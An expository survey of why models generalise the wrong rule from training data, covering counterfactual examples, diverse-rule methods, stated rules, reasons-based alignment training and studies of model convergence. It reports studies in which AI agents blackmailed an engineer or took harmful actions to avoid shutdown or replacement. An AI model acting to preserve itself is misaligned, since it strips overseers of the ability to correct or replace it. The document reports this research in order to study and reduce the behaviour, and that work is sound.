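If a small addition to the training makes a model learn the intended rule without lowering its held-out accuracy, the original data did not determine which rule the model would learn. Researchers have tried adding more examples, a choice between candidate rules, a statement of the intended rule, and the reasons for it.

### More varied examples

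The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the competing rules disagree. The star-and-moon images varied in shape, location and size, with two values for each. That makes eight combinations, but the training set contained only two of them, big stars in one pair of quarters and small moons in the other. Adding one small star in a moon's quarter would rule out both the location rule and the pixel-counting rule. More complicated rules would still fit, such as going by shape but calling big moons stars, and only examples of all eight combinations would exclude every rule of this kind. With 20 two-valued features, there are more than a million combinations, so even designers who vary their data rely on the learner's inductive bias for most cases.

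When only a few examples can be added, counterfactual ones help most. Each is a copy of an existing example with one detail changed, such as ink added to or removed from an image of a mole, and its label shows whether that detail matters. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) lists counterfactual examples, data from several environments and data that change over time among the kinds of data that can teach a model to cope with new situations.

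Adding examples worked for the coin, the questions about inventors and the repainted photographs, but in each case the researchers already knew which cue to vary. Developers often learn which cue matters only after a model has failed. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Such training had been enough when people used models mostly for chat.

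The researchers then added tool descriptions to the same training requests, though the requests didn't need tools, and made the standing instructions more varied. The model improved somewhat faster on tests like the blackmail scenario. The presence of tools is an obvious thing to vary in hindsight, but people can't write counterexamples for a feature no one has thought of, and they can't tell from the training data that a feature matters if it never varies there.

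### Several rules, then a choice

Designers can have an algorithm search for the competing rules, instead of listing them themselves, and then choose one. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, DivDis, which gives a network several outputs. Each output has to fit the labelled examples, while a penalty discourages the outputs from resembling each other on extra unlabelled examples.

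For example, suppose every labelled image shows either a smiling face with a red bar under it (class A) or a frowning face with a blue bar under it (class B). Four rules based on expression and colour fit these labels.

| Rule | Smiling, red | Frowning, blue | Smiling, blue | Frowning, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | A | B | A | B |
| Colour | A | B | B | A |
| A if smiling or red | A | B | A | A |
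| A if smiling and red | A | B | B | B |

The DivDis penalty uses mutual information, which measures how much one output reveals about another. Suppose the unlabelled images contain all four kinds of face in equal numbers. Two copies of the colour rule then share one bit, because either answer determines the other. The expression rule and the colour rule share none, because knowing a bar's colour doesn't help predict the expression of the face above it. Every other pair of rules in the table shares at least 0.12 bits. With two outputs, the penalty is therefore lowest when one follows expression and the other follows colour, even though nobody has labelled a mixed image. If the unlabelled images included no mixed ones, all four rules would give the same answers and the penalty couldn't separate them.

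A real network has more options than these four. For example, one of its outputs could fit the labelled faces but classify the mixed ones by hair length, and the outputs would still differ. Armstrong's team tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm that also combines unlabelled data with a search for diverse rules, on images like these. ACE separated expression from colour, although colour is much easier for a network to learn. Both cues are conspicuous, so the result is weak evidence of how ACE would handle subtler ones.

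Teney and colleagues separate predictors by what they are sensitive to, not by their answers on unlabelled images. The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of a predictor $f$ is the direction in which a small change to the input $x$ would change the output most. For each pair of predictors, training adds the penalty

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big)$$

This measure is 1 when both predictors respond to the same change in the image and 0 when they respond to changes in perpendicular directions. Two predictors can satisfy the penalty without differing in a useful way, because one can rely on a single pixel and the other on the pixel next to it. The researchers therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. They estimate which changes do occur from unlabelled images, ideally including images of the kinds the predictors will meet in use.

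They tested the method on collages of a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures indicated the label in training, but only one did in each of the four tests.

| Accuracy when only this picture indicates the label | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
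| First penalty only, 1,024 predictors | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both penalties, 8 predictors | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties, after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Training on data like the test | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

With ordinary training, the model used only the handwritten digit, as gradient starvation would predict. On each test, the best of the eight fine-tuned predictors did about as well as a model trained on that test's own kind of data, but the researchers used the test labels to identify the best one. Someone without labels from the new situation wouldn't know which of the eight to trust, and simply combining their answers failed completely. The unlabelled images also included every combination of the four pictures, so the researchers had already supplied much of the information about what could vary.

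Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Their agent first trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

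The agent could then show a person a high-scoring image for each candidate reward and ask which was right, so the person supplied one bit of information. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels. An agent with ordinary training got it in 59.1%, and a "prudent" agent, which received no answer and pursued the average of the two rewards, got it in 65.4%.

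Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, but that figure depends on their baseline. They subtract 55.5%, the score of an agent that moves and jumps to the right at random, which leaves 3.6 points for ordinary training and 16.2 for ACE. Their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues say that a member of the earlier team confirmed the difference and considered the new scoring reasonable.

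The random agent is still a poor baseline for this purpose. The researchers suggest that the ordinary agent may have gained its 3.6 points just by avoiding monsters and lava. The fourfold ratio would then compare ACE's ability to seek the coin with the ordinary agent's ability to stay alive. The 12.6-point difference between the two agents is more informative. Some of it could come from extra practice on levels like those in the test, although 100,000 steps is very little next to the original 200 million. ACE also missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

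One bit was enough because people had already supplied most of the other information. Someone had to provide levels with the coin in new places and let the agent explore them before its goal was settled, which is harmless in a game but might not be elsewhere. The intended rule had to be among the candidates, and a person had to recognise it from a picture, which is easy with a coin. If one candidate rewarded honest answers and the other rewarded whatever the evaluator would believe, the best example of each might look the same to the evaluator. The prudent agent avoids choosing between the two goals, but only because an agent in CoinRun can get the coin on its way to the end, and many pairs of goals can't be combined like that.

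### The rule in words

Designers who know the intended rule can also state it. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 arithmetic examples, such as f(15, 19) = 17. The answer is always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second, so a model could learn either rule. The two rules give different answers on the test examples. For f(17, 5), adding 2 to the first number gives 19, and subtracting 2 from the second gives 3.

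The statement specified only which number to use, so the model still had to learn the arithmetic from the examples. The researchers left the statement out during testing. Putting it before every training example didn't reliably help. Both rules give the right answer on every one of these examples, so training did little to make the model connect the statement with the answer.

Their own method, contrastive prior steering, combines three losses:

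$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma \mathcal{L}_-\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss on the example alone, $\mathcal{L}_+$ is the loss when the example follows a statement of the intended rule, and $\mathcal{L}_-$ is the loss when it follows a statement of the rival rule. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the statements count. Because of the minus sign, training discourages the model from giving the right answer after a statement of the rival rule. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer the designers intended.

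| Training method | Intended rule uses the first number | Intended rule uses the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended rule stated before each example | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both rules stated, with an instruction to follow one | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Three losses, all with a plus sign | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| Contrastive prior steering | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The statement therefore supplied almost exactly what the examples had left open. It isn't obvious why the minus sign helps. Both rules are correct on the training examples, so the minus sign penalises the model for a correct answer. One plausible explanation is that the rival statement prompts the model to calculate from the wrong number, and the penalty then weakens that calculation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully explain the effect.

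Their second task was harder because the data favoured the wrong cue. Models had to choose among five diagnoses using invented patient histories, some of which included an early suggestion. In training, the suggestion was right 70% of the time. Models diagnosed only about two-thirds of cases correctly without a suggestion, so using one would probably improve accuracy on the training source. This looks like a structural conflict, at least for models of this ability.

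In their statement, the researchers told the model to treat suggestions as hypotheses, not evidence. Its accuracy with misleading suggestions was 45.2%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Misleading suggestions still lowered accuracy considerably, since the model reached 68.2% on the same cases without suggestions.

The method also helped a little on the word-overlap test, where the copies of BERT had differed. On pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, Llama's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.5%. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, even though Llama is far larger than BERT and the researchers had told it what to avoid.

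The wording of the statement also affects the results. Gao and colleagues compared five pairs of statements for identifying toxic comments. All five pairs improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but two that focused on particular kinds of comment did worst. One of these included an instruction to treat toxicity outside its chosen category as harmless, which introduced a new error.

A statement of a concept helps only if the model understands its words as people do. "First" has a settled meaning, but a statement of what "helpful" means would contain words like "useful" and "need", which are just as hard to apply to new cases. Kripke's sceptic raises the same problem when someone explains "plus" by appealing to counting, since the meaning of "count" can be doubted in the same way. Language models can at least use what they learned about these words in pretraining.

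### Reasons and principles

Examples of good behaviour can leave open why the behaviour is good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to valuing American things.

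After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies that had read the documents but had not been trained on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. So both the documents and the chats contributed, and the documents determined which value the model extended to other subjects.

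Li and colleagues then trained models on documents about self-preservation and tested whether, as agents, they would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Training on both the documents and example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, example conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more data, the examples with reasoning caught up with the combined training on Qwen3-32B, so an explanation may partly substitute for more examples.

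Kutasov and colleagues found that including reasons in the training examples also helped. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so examples of good behaviour alone had not taught the model what the researchers wanted it to learn.

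Training data that resembled the tests less worked even better. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never faced the dilemma itself. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data reduced misaligned behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader assessment of behaviour.

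The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers' general quality. In the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved other aspects of the answers as well as the reasons. A stricter test would keep the advice and its quality the same and replace the reasons with equally well-written but irrelevant ones.

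Models can learn even principles too narrowly. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models did not fully identify with the character described in the documents.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios resembling their tests can suppress the measured problem without improving behaviour in other situations. Their successes show that some data generalise much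 better than others, but not that developers can usually tell in advance which data will do so.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report broader success with ten known problems, including deception and flattery. They had AI agents design training methods for each problem. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But people had already identified these problems and collected many examples of them in public benchmarks. Making a fix work on new examples of a known problem is easier than making a model behave well in a situation nobody has described.

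Other methods try to block the unwanted lesson instead of teaching the intended one. In inoculation prompting, developers who have to train on flawed answers add an instruction that asks for the flaw during training, then leave it out afterwards. The instruction explains the flawed answers, much as the users' requests did in the control experiment on insecure code. Kutasov and colleagues instead placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, and report that this reduced misalignment further.

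Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, works on the model's internal activity. Researchers look for a direction $v$, of length 1, that corresponds to an unwanted concept, and remove it from the activity $h$ at a chosen layer throughout fine-tuning:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model then can't use that direction to fit the examples, so it has to fit them another way. Like inoculation prompting, the method requires someone to know which lesson to block.

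### Evidence from inside the network

A classifier can fail in a new situation even though it has learned the features it needs. The last layer of a typical classifier takes weighted sums of features computed by the earlier layers. In the early 2020s, researchers began correcting shortcuts by keeping the earlier layers fixed and retraining the last one on a small dataset in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. When this works, the earlier layers must already have represented something close to the intended feature, but the original last layer gave it too little weight.

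Teney and colleagues found similar evidence in a network that detects tumours in images of tissue. It had trained on images from some hospitals and was right 68.4% of the time on images from others. They kept its features fixed and trained 12 new last layers with their two penalties. After further steps that added little, the best resulting classifier scored 82.5%. So the original features already contained most of the information needed for the new hospitals.

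The researchers again used labels from the new hospitals to choose the best classifier. They estimate that fewer than 1,000 labelled images would be enough, since accuracy on such a sample correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals wouldn't have helped, because it was unrelated to accuracy on the new ones. The best classifier for one set of new hospitals usually wasn't the best for another.

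Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict failures without any data from the new situation. They treat the internal activity produced by all images of one class as a cloud of points, and ask how many dimensions a network needs to keep the clouds separate. Their formula for this number is

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D}{\Psi\left(1 + R^{-2}\right)}$$

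Here $P$ is the number of classes, $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which each cloud varies, and $R$ is its spread. The utility $\Psi$, between 0 and 1, is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them.

A small $D$ makes the training classes easier to separate, but it can mean that the network relies on few features. The researchers trained many networks on ten image classes, then kept the features fixed and trained new last layers to recognise other classes. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes differed greatly on the new ones, and those with lower $D$ and $\Psi$ tended to do worse.

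They then compared older and newer versions of published ImageNet networks on nine other image collections. The two measures correctly predicted which version would do better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right only 37% of the time. However, the measures ranked the older version higher in nearly every case. By our count from the published scores, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126, so the measures did only slightly better than that simple rule. The measures also did badly on two of the three vision transformers, a newer type of network.

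The experiments test whether a network's features are useful for new classes, not how it will classify a cow on a beach. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but distorted the images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with the geometry no longer held.

Retraining the last layer shows which features are available, and the geometry measures rank networks by how well their features may transfer, but neither approach can identify the rule a model will follow in a new case. Predicting a particular answer requires a candidate rule and a way to test it, as when Mini and colleagues redirected the maze agent by changing the network's record of where the cheese was. Lindsey describes a similar shift in Anthropic's interpretability research, from trying to understand networks completely to detecting hidden misbehaviour and tracing its causes. Such investigations often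 begin after a model has done something wrong, when developers already know which case to examine.

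## Do models converge, and do they agree with people?

Most of the researchers in the previous sections were looking for failures, so their results could make models seem worse at handling new data than they are. There is also good evidence that, on many ordinary datasets, the models that do best on held-out examples also do best on other data, and that larger language models trained with different seeds grow more alike late in training.

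### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared how well more than 3,000 models performed on held-out data and on data from a new source. The models ranged from neural networks to much older methods, such as giving each image the label of the most similar training images. Some of the new data closely imitated the original collection, and some came from other collections with the same labels. Other tests used artificially altered images, or images that reflected real changes, such as satellite pictures from later years and photos from wildlife cameras in different places.

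The researchers rescaled both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The models then fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{held-out}}) + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the two sources of data but hardly at all on the kind of model. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected set of test photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models for satellite images. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not off it. The fit was looser for the wildlife photographs, at 88.1% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% for models trained from scratch.

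A model on the line can still do much worse on the new data than on held-out data, but the models stay in the same order. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model that scores 95% on held-out data would score 87% on the new data, and one that scores 80% would score 63%. If each network learned an arbitrary one of the rules that fit, scores on the new data should scatter, and on these datasets they mostly didn't.

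This is compatible with the retraining experiments, even though copies with the same held-out accuracy got different stress-test scores there, because Miller and colleagues included models of very different quality. Suppose accuracy on the new data varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. A line that explains 99% of the variance still leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points around it, which is not far below the 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images.

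On one medical dataset, held-out accuracy hardly predicted accuracy on new images. The models had to detect breast cancer in patches of tissue, and the new images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so the random seed alone doesn't explain it. Heavily altering the training images reduced the variation considerably but didn't remove it.

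### What the average hides

Many researchers took accuracy on the line to mean that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the test sets are at fault because they never change the misleading cue. If the new photographs of cows also show grass, a network that relies on grass loses no accuracy. The researchers derived conditions under which a change of source would expose such a network, and showed that the line disappears when these conditions hold. They also audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed the line. But the line would also appear if the models used no harmful shortcuts, so it doesn't by itself show that a dataset is at fault.

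Results on individual test examples give more direct evidence. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for large groups of examples on which models with better held-out accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

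| Task | Examples from the new source | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, abnormal or not | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumours in tissue, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects, from a new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wild animals, from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
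| Objects, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 over the group of 55,000, which made up 77% of them. Both can be true only if the models with higher held-out accuracy gained more than about three times as many percentage points on the other 23% as they lost on the 77%. A hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy could therefore get one that is worse for most of its patients.

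A search like this might find a negative group by luck in almost any data, so the researchers chose each group using some of the models and checked it on others. They also looked at the examples that models most often got wrong. The correlation there was close to zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the effect. It is less clear what the X-rays in the group have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. But the label for less common pleural conditions applied to 68% of the group and 61% of all the images, a small difference. A stricter check would be to describe the group in medical terms and then test that description on new patients.

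The negative pattern can also hold for a whole dataset. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which the models that did best on new data had lower held-out accuracy than some others, as one would expect from a structural conflict. Researchers who select models by held-out accuracy, as is common, would discard these models and miss the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

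Accuracy on the line is still a strong result for the datasets where it holds, and it counts against the idea that a network's behaviour on new data is close to arbitrary. We can infer much less from it about new situations in which a particular cue stops working.

### Language models from different seeds

A language model that perfectly matched the source of its training text would give every possible next word its true probability, so copies that did this would make identical predictions even if they were trained with different random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested whether real models' predictions become more alike as they train. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, with five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

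To compare two copies, they took the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the copies gave to each possible next token $s$ and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two copies agree exactly. If one copy gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20% while the other gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.19. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in held-out text.

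The copies grew more alike at some stages of training and less alike at others. For the first 16 steps they hardly differed, because they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Between steps 16 and 256 they became much more similar, because they were all learning how common each token is and ignoring the context. From then until about step 2,000 they diverged sharply as they began to use the context in different ways. After that the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Every model's predictions of real text improved throughout, so falling loss did not show that the copies were learning the same thing.

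The convergence was also uneven. Copies came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, including words like "honest" and "cruel". On rare tokens, they were less alike at the end of training than at the start. The lower agreement on words like "honest" is only weak evidence that the copies learned different concepts, because two copies can disagree about whether "honest" is the next word while agreeing about which people are honest.

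"Larger" here means 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. If the trend continues, copies of a frontier model might agree closely on ordinary text, but we can't infer that from models a thousand times smaller. The theoretical reason to expect convergence also covers only text like the training text, so two copies that agree perfectly there could still differ in a situation that the text never describes.

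### Do networks represent the world in the same way?

Models that give different answers could still have similar internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. Early measurements seemed to support this, since larger models had more similar representations.

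Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measurements favour larger models whether or not they have anything in common. A network turns each input into a list of numbers. Take two unrelated networks whose lists have lengths $d_x$ and $d_y$, with all the numbers independent and on a standard scale, and measure the covariance between every number in one list and every number in the other over $n$ inputs. The expected sum of the squared covariances is

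$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

and not zero, so wider networks look more similar by chance. Deeper networks also have an unfair advantage, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers offer 144 chances of a good match, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's response to a cow might be paired with the other's response to a train. They repeated the measurement, including the search for the best layers, many times on the shuffled data and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared.

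Agreement about neighbours survived. For each input, the researchers listed the $k$ inputs that each network places closest to it, then measured how much two networks' lists overlap. With $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, whatever the networks' width. Image models and language models agreed on neighbours well beyond chance, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived are local but also differ from the others in what they compare, so it wasn't clear which difference mattered.

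Models that share neighbours group things in roughly the same way, but this is weaker evidence that they agree on exactly which things a concept covers. A husky and a wolf are close neighbours in almost any sensible arrangement of animals, even though the boundary of "dog" runs between them.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a related and more ambitious idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. For instance, a balloon's temperature and pressure affect things outside it, but the exact position of each molecule makes almost no difference. Wentworth argues that the structure of the world therefore makes certain summaries useful, that many kinds of learner will discover the same ones, and that most human concepts are among them. If so, a capable AI system would learn concepts like "tree" because they are useful for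 dividing up the world, without anyone having to specify them.

The survival of shared neighbourhoods fits this hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the networks learned from similar data, since people chose the photographs and wrote the text. Even if the hypothesis is true, it is about which concepts a system has, so it wouldn't rule out shortcuts. A shortcut such as grass is often a natural concept too. The hypothesis is more plausible for trees than for "helpful" or "fair", whose boundaries depend partly on human interests and customs.

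### Models that agree and are wrong

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. All 100 copies of BERT got the same passive sentences wrong, and fine-tuning had similar side effects in different models, including some that nobody wanted.

The difference matters because engineers sometimes use agreement between models to estimate accuracy when they have no labels for the new data. This works well when models' accuracy on the new data has a linear relationship with their accuracy on the original data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) tested the method on data with a misleading cue and found that it overestimated accuracy, because the models agreed more often than they were right. For example, two networks that both rely on grass to recognize cows will agree on the wrong answer for a cow on a beach.

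Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there were four options and the models picked at random among the wrong ones, they would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which might mislead people too, so shared errors aren't always evidence of a shared shortcut.

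Models that handle images often fail for the same reasons. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles into eleven causes. When at least five models failed a puzzle, a median of 80% of those failures had the same cause. That is far more overlap than chance would give, even with only eleven categories. The most common causes were missing a decisive detail and misidentifying an object or a person's role, while only 5% of all failures came from faulty abstract reasoning. So models from different developers have converged to some extent, including in the mistakes they make.

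### Where people and models go wrong

If a model and a person have learned the same rule, they should tend to get the same cases wrong. Overall accuracy can't show whether they do. A model can match people's accuracy on ordinary photographs while using different evidence, as models with a texture bias do.

*HumanVQA* (2026) gave people and models the same questions about pictures and compared their mistakes item by item. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best result, missing only 28 items that people got right. Every model also got between 32 and 71 items right that people missed. By this measure, Gemini did slightly better than people did as a group, but each got dozens of items right that the other missed.

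Three of the source datasets supplied 76% of the items that people missed, but only 30% of all items. The eleven strongest models all solved 18 items that at most half the people got right, and nine of these came from V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. People probably overlooked the details because of limited eyesight or patience, which have little to do with concepts.

The models' failures had no such pattern. At least 85% of people answered 518 of the items correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, so about half of the easy items were missed by at least one model, but only two were missed by nine or more. This looks different from the shared failures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, perhaps because those came from puzzles chosen to test intuition about scenes, where many models have the same weakness. On easier questions, each model seems to have its own weak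 points, so someone who knew one model well would have trouble predicting where another would fail.

*GestaltBench* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in tests of combining local details into a whole. On one kind of puzzle, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%. On another, the best model scored 18% and people scored 89%. People did moderately well on nearly every kind, while the models did well on a few and very badly on most. Only seven people took part, so the human averages are rough, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the 71-point gap.

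Researchers can use optical illusions to test what a model knows about people's judgments separately from how it judges things itself. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) recreated ten types of illusion, such as lines of equal length that look unequal, for which an earlier study had recorded the choices of 256 people. The illusions rarely fooled leading models. Across images, the correlation between the models' own errors and people's was only 0.10 to 0.30. When the researchers instead asked the models how people would answer, the correlation rose to between 0.66 and 0.76. When asked to answer as a young adult, Google's Gemini showed an illusion effect 84% as large as people's, up from 20%. The same instruction hardly changed the answers of two other models.

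A model gains nothing from being fooled by an illusion if its task is to judge which line is longer. But if a designer wanted a model to judge which line *looks* longer, people's responses would be the standard, and these models would fail even though they can predict those responses fairly well. The predictions may also rely on famous illusions memorized from textbooks, in which case they wouldn't help with an unfamiliar picture.

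### Defining a concept and applying it

Something similar happens with verbal concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But when they judged whether an example fit a concept they had defined correctly, their accuracy was only about halfway between chance and perfect. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

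The paper argues that a teacher can test a student's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people tend to misunderstand it in familiar ways, which the questions target. A model could pass the same exam and still misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness, since it can miss errors that appear only on data from outside the training source, just as the exam can miss misunderstandings that people don't have.

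Those models are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how many remain, using 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions. The questions are easy for people, and one task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strictest score, which counts a family only if the model gets all four versions right on each of four attempts, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

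If each of those sixteen answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes are concentrated in a minority of questions and the models are very reliable on the rest. The best models also solved every family when allowed several attempts, so they were able to solve them but didn't do so consistently. Errors in reading the picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in the image and 23% involved miscounting. Giving the models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

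The figures are a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The strict score also combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model may answer the identical question differently on two attempts because its text generation is partly random. Or it may always get one version right and another wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the six ways of asking about a sum, because it follows some rule that treats the versions differently. Only the second kind is evidence about whether the model's concept has the right boundaries.

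### Rats, students and other people

Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, which surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the different paints, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for smell. The story rests on one scientist's recollection from the early 1990s, but comparative psychologists know the problem well and call it unintended cue learning.

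People also take shortcuts. A student who memorises a chapter on Hannibal, including how many elephants he had, can score higher on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the history. People also use the background of a picture to recognise an object faster when it is in its usual setting, though their performance drops much less than a network's when that setting is missing.

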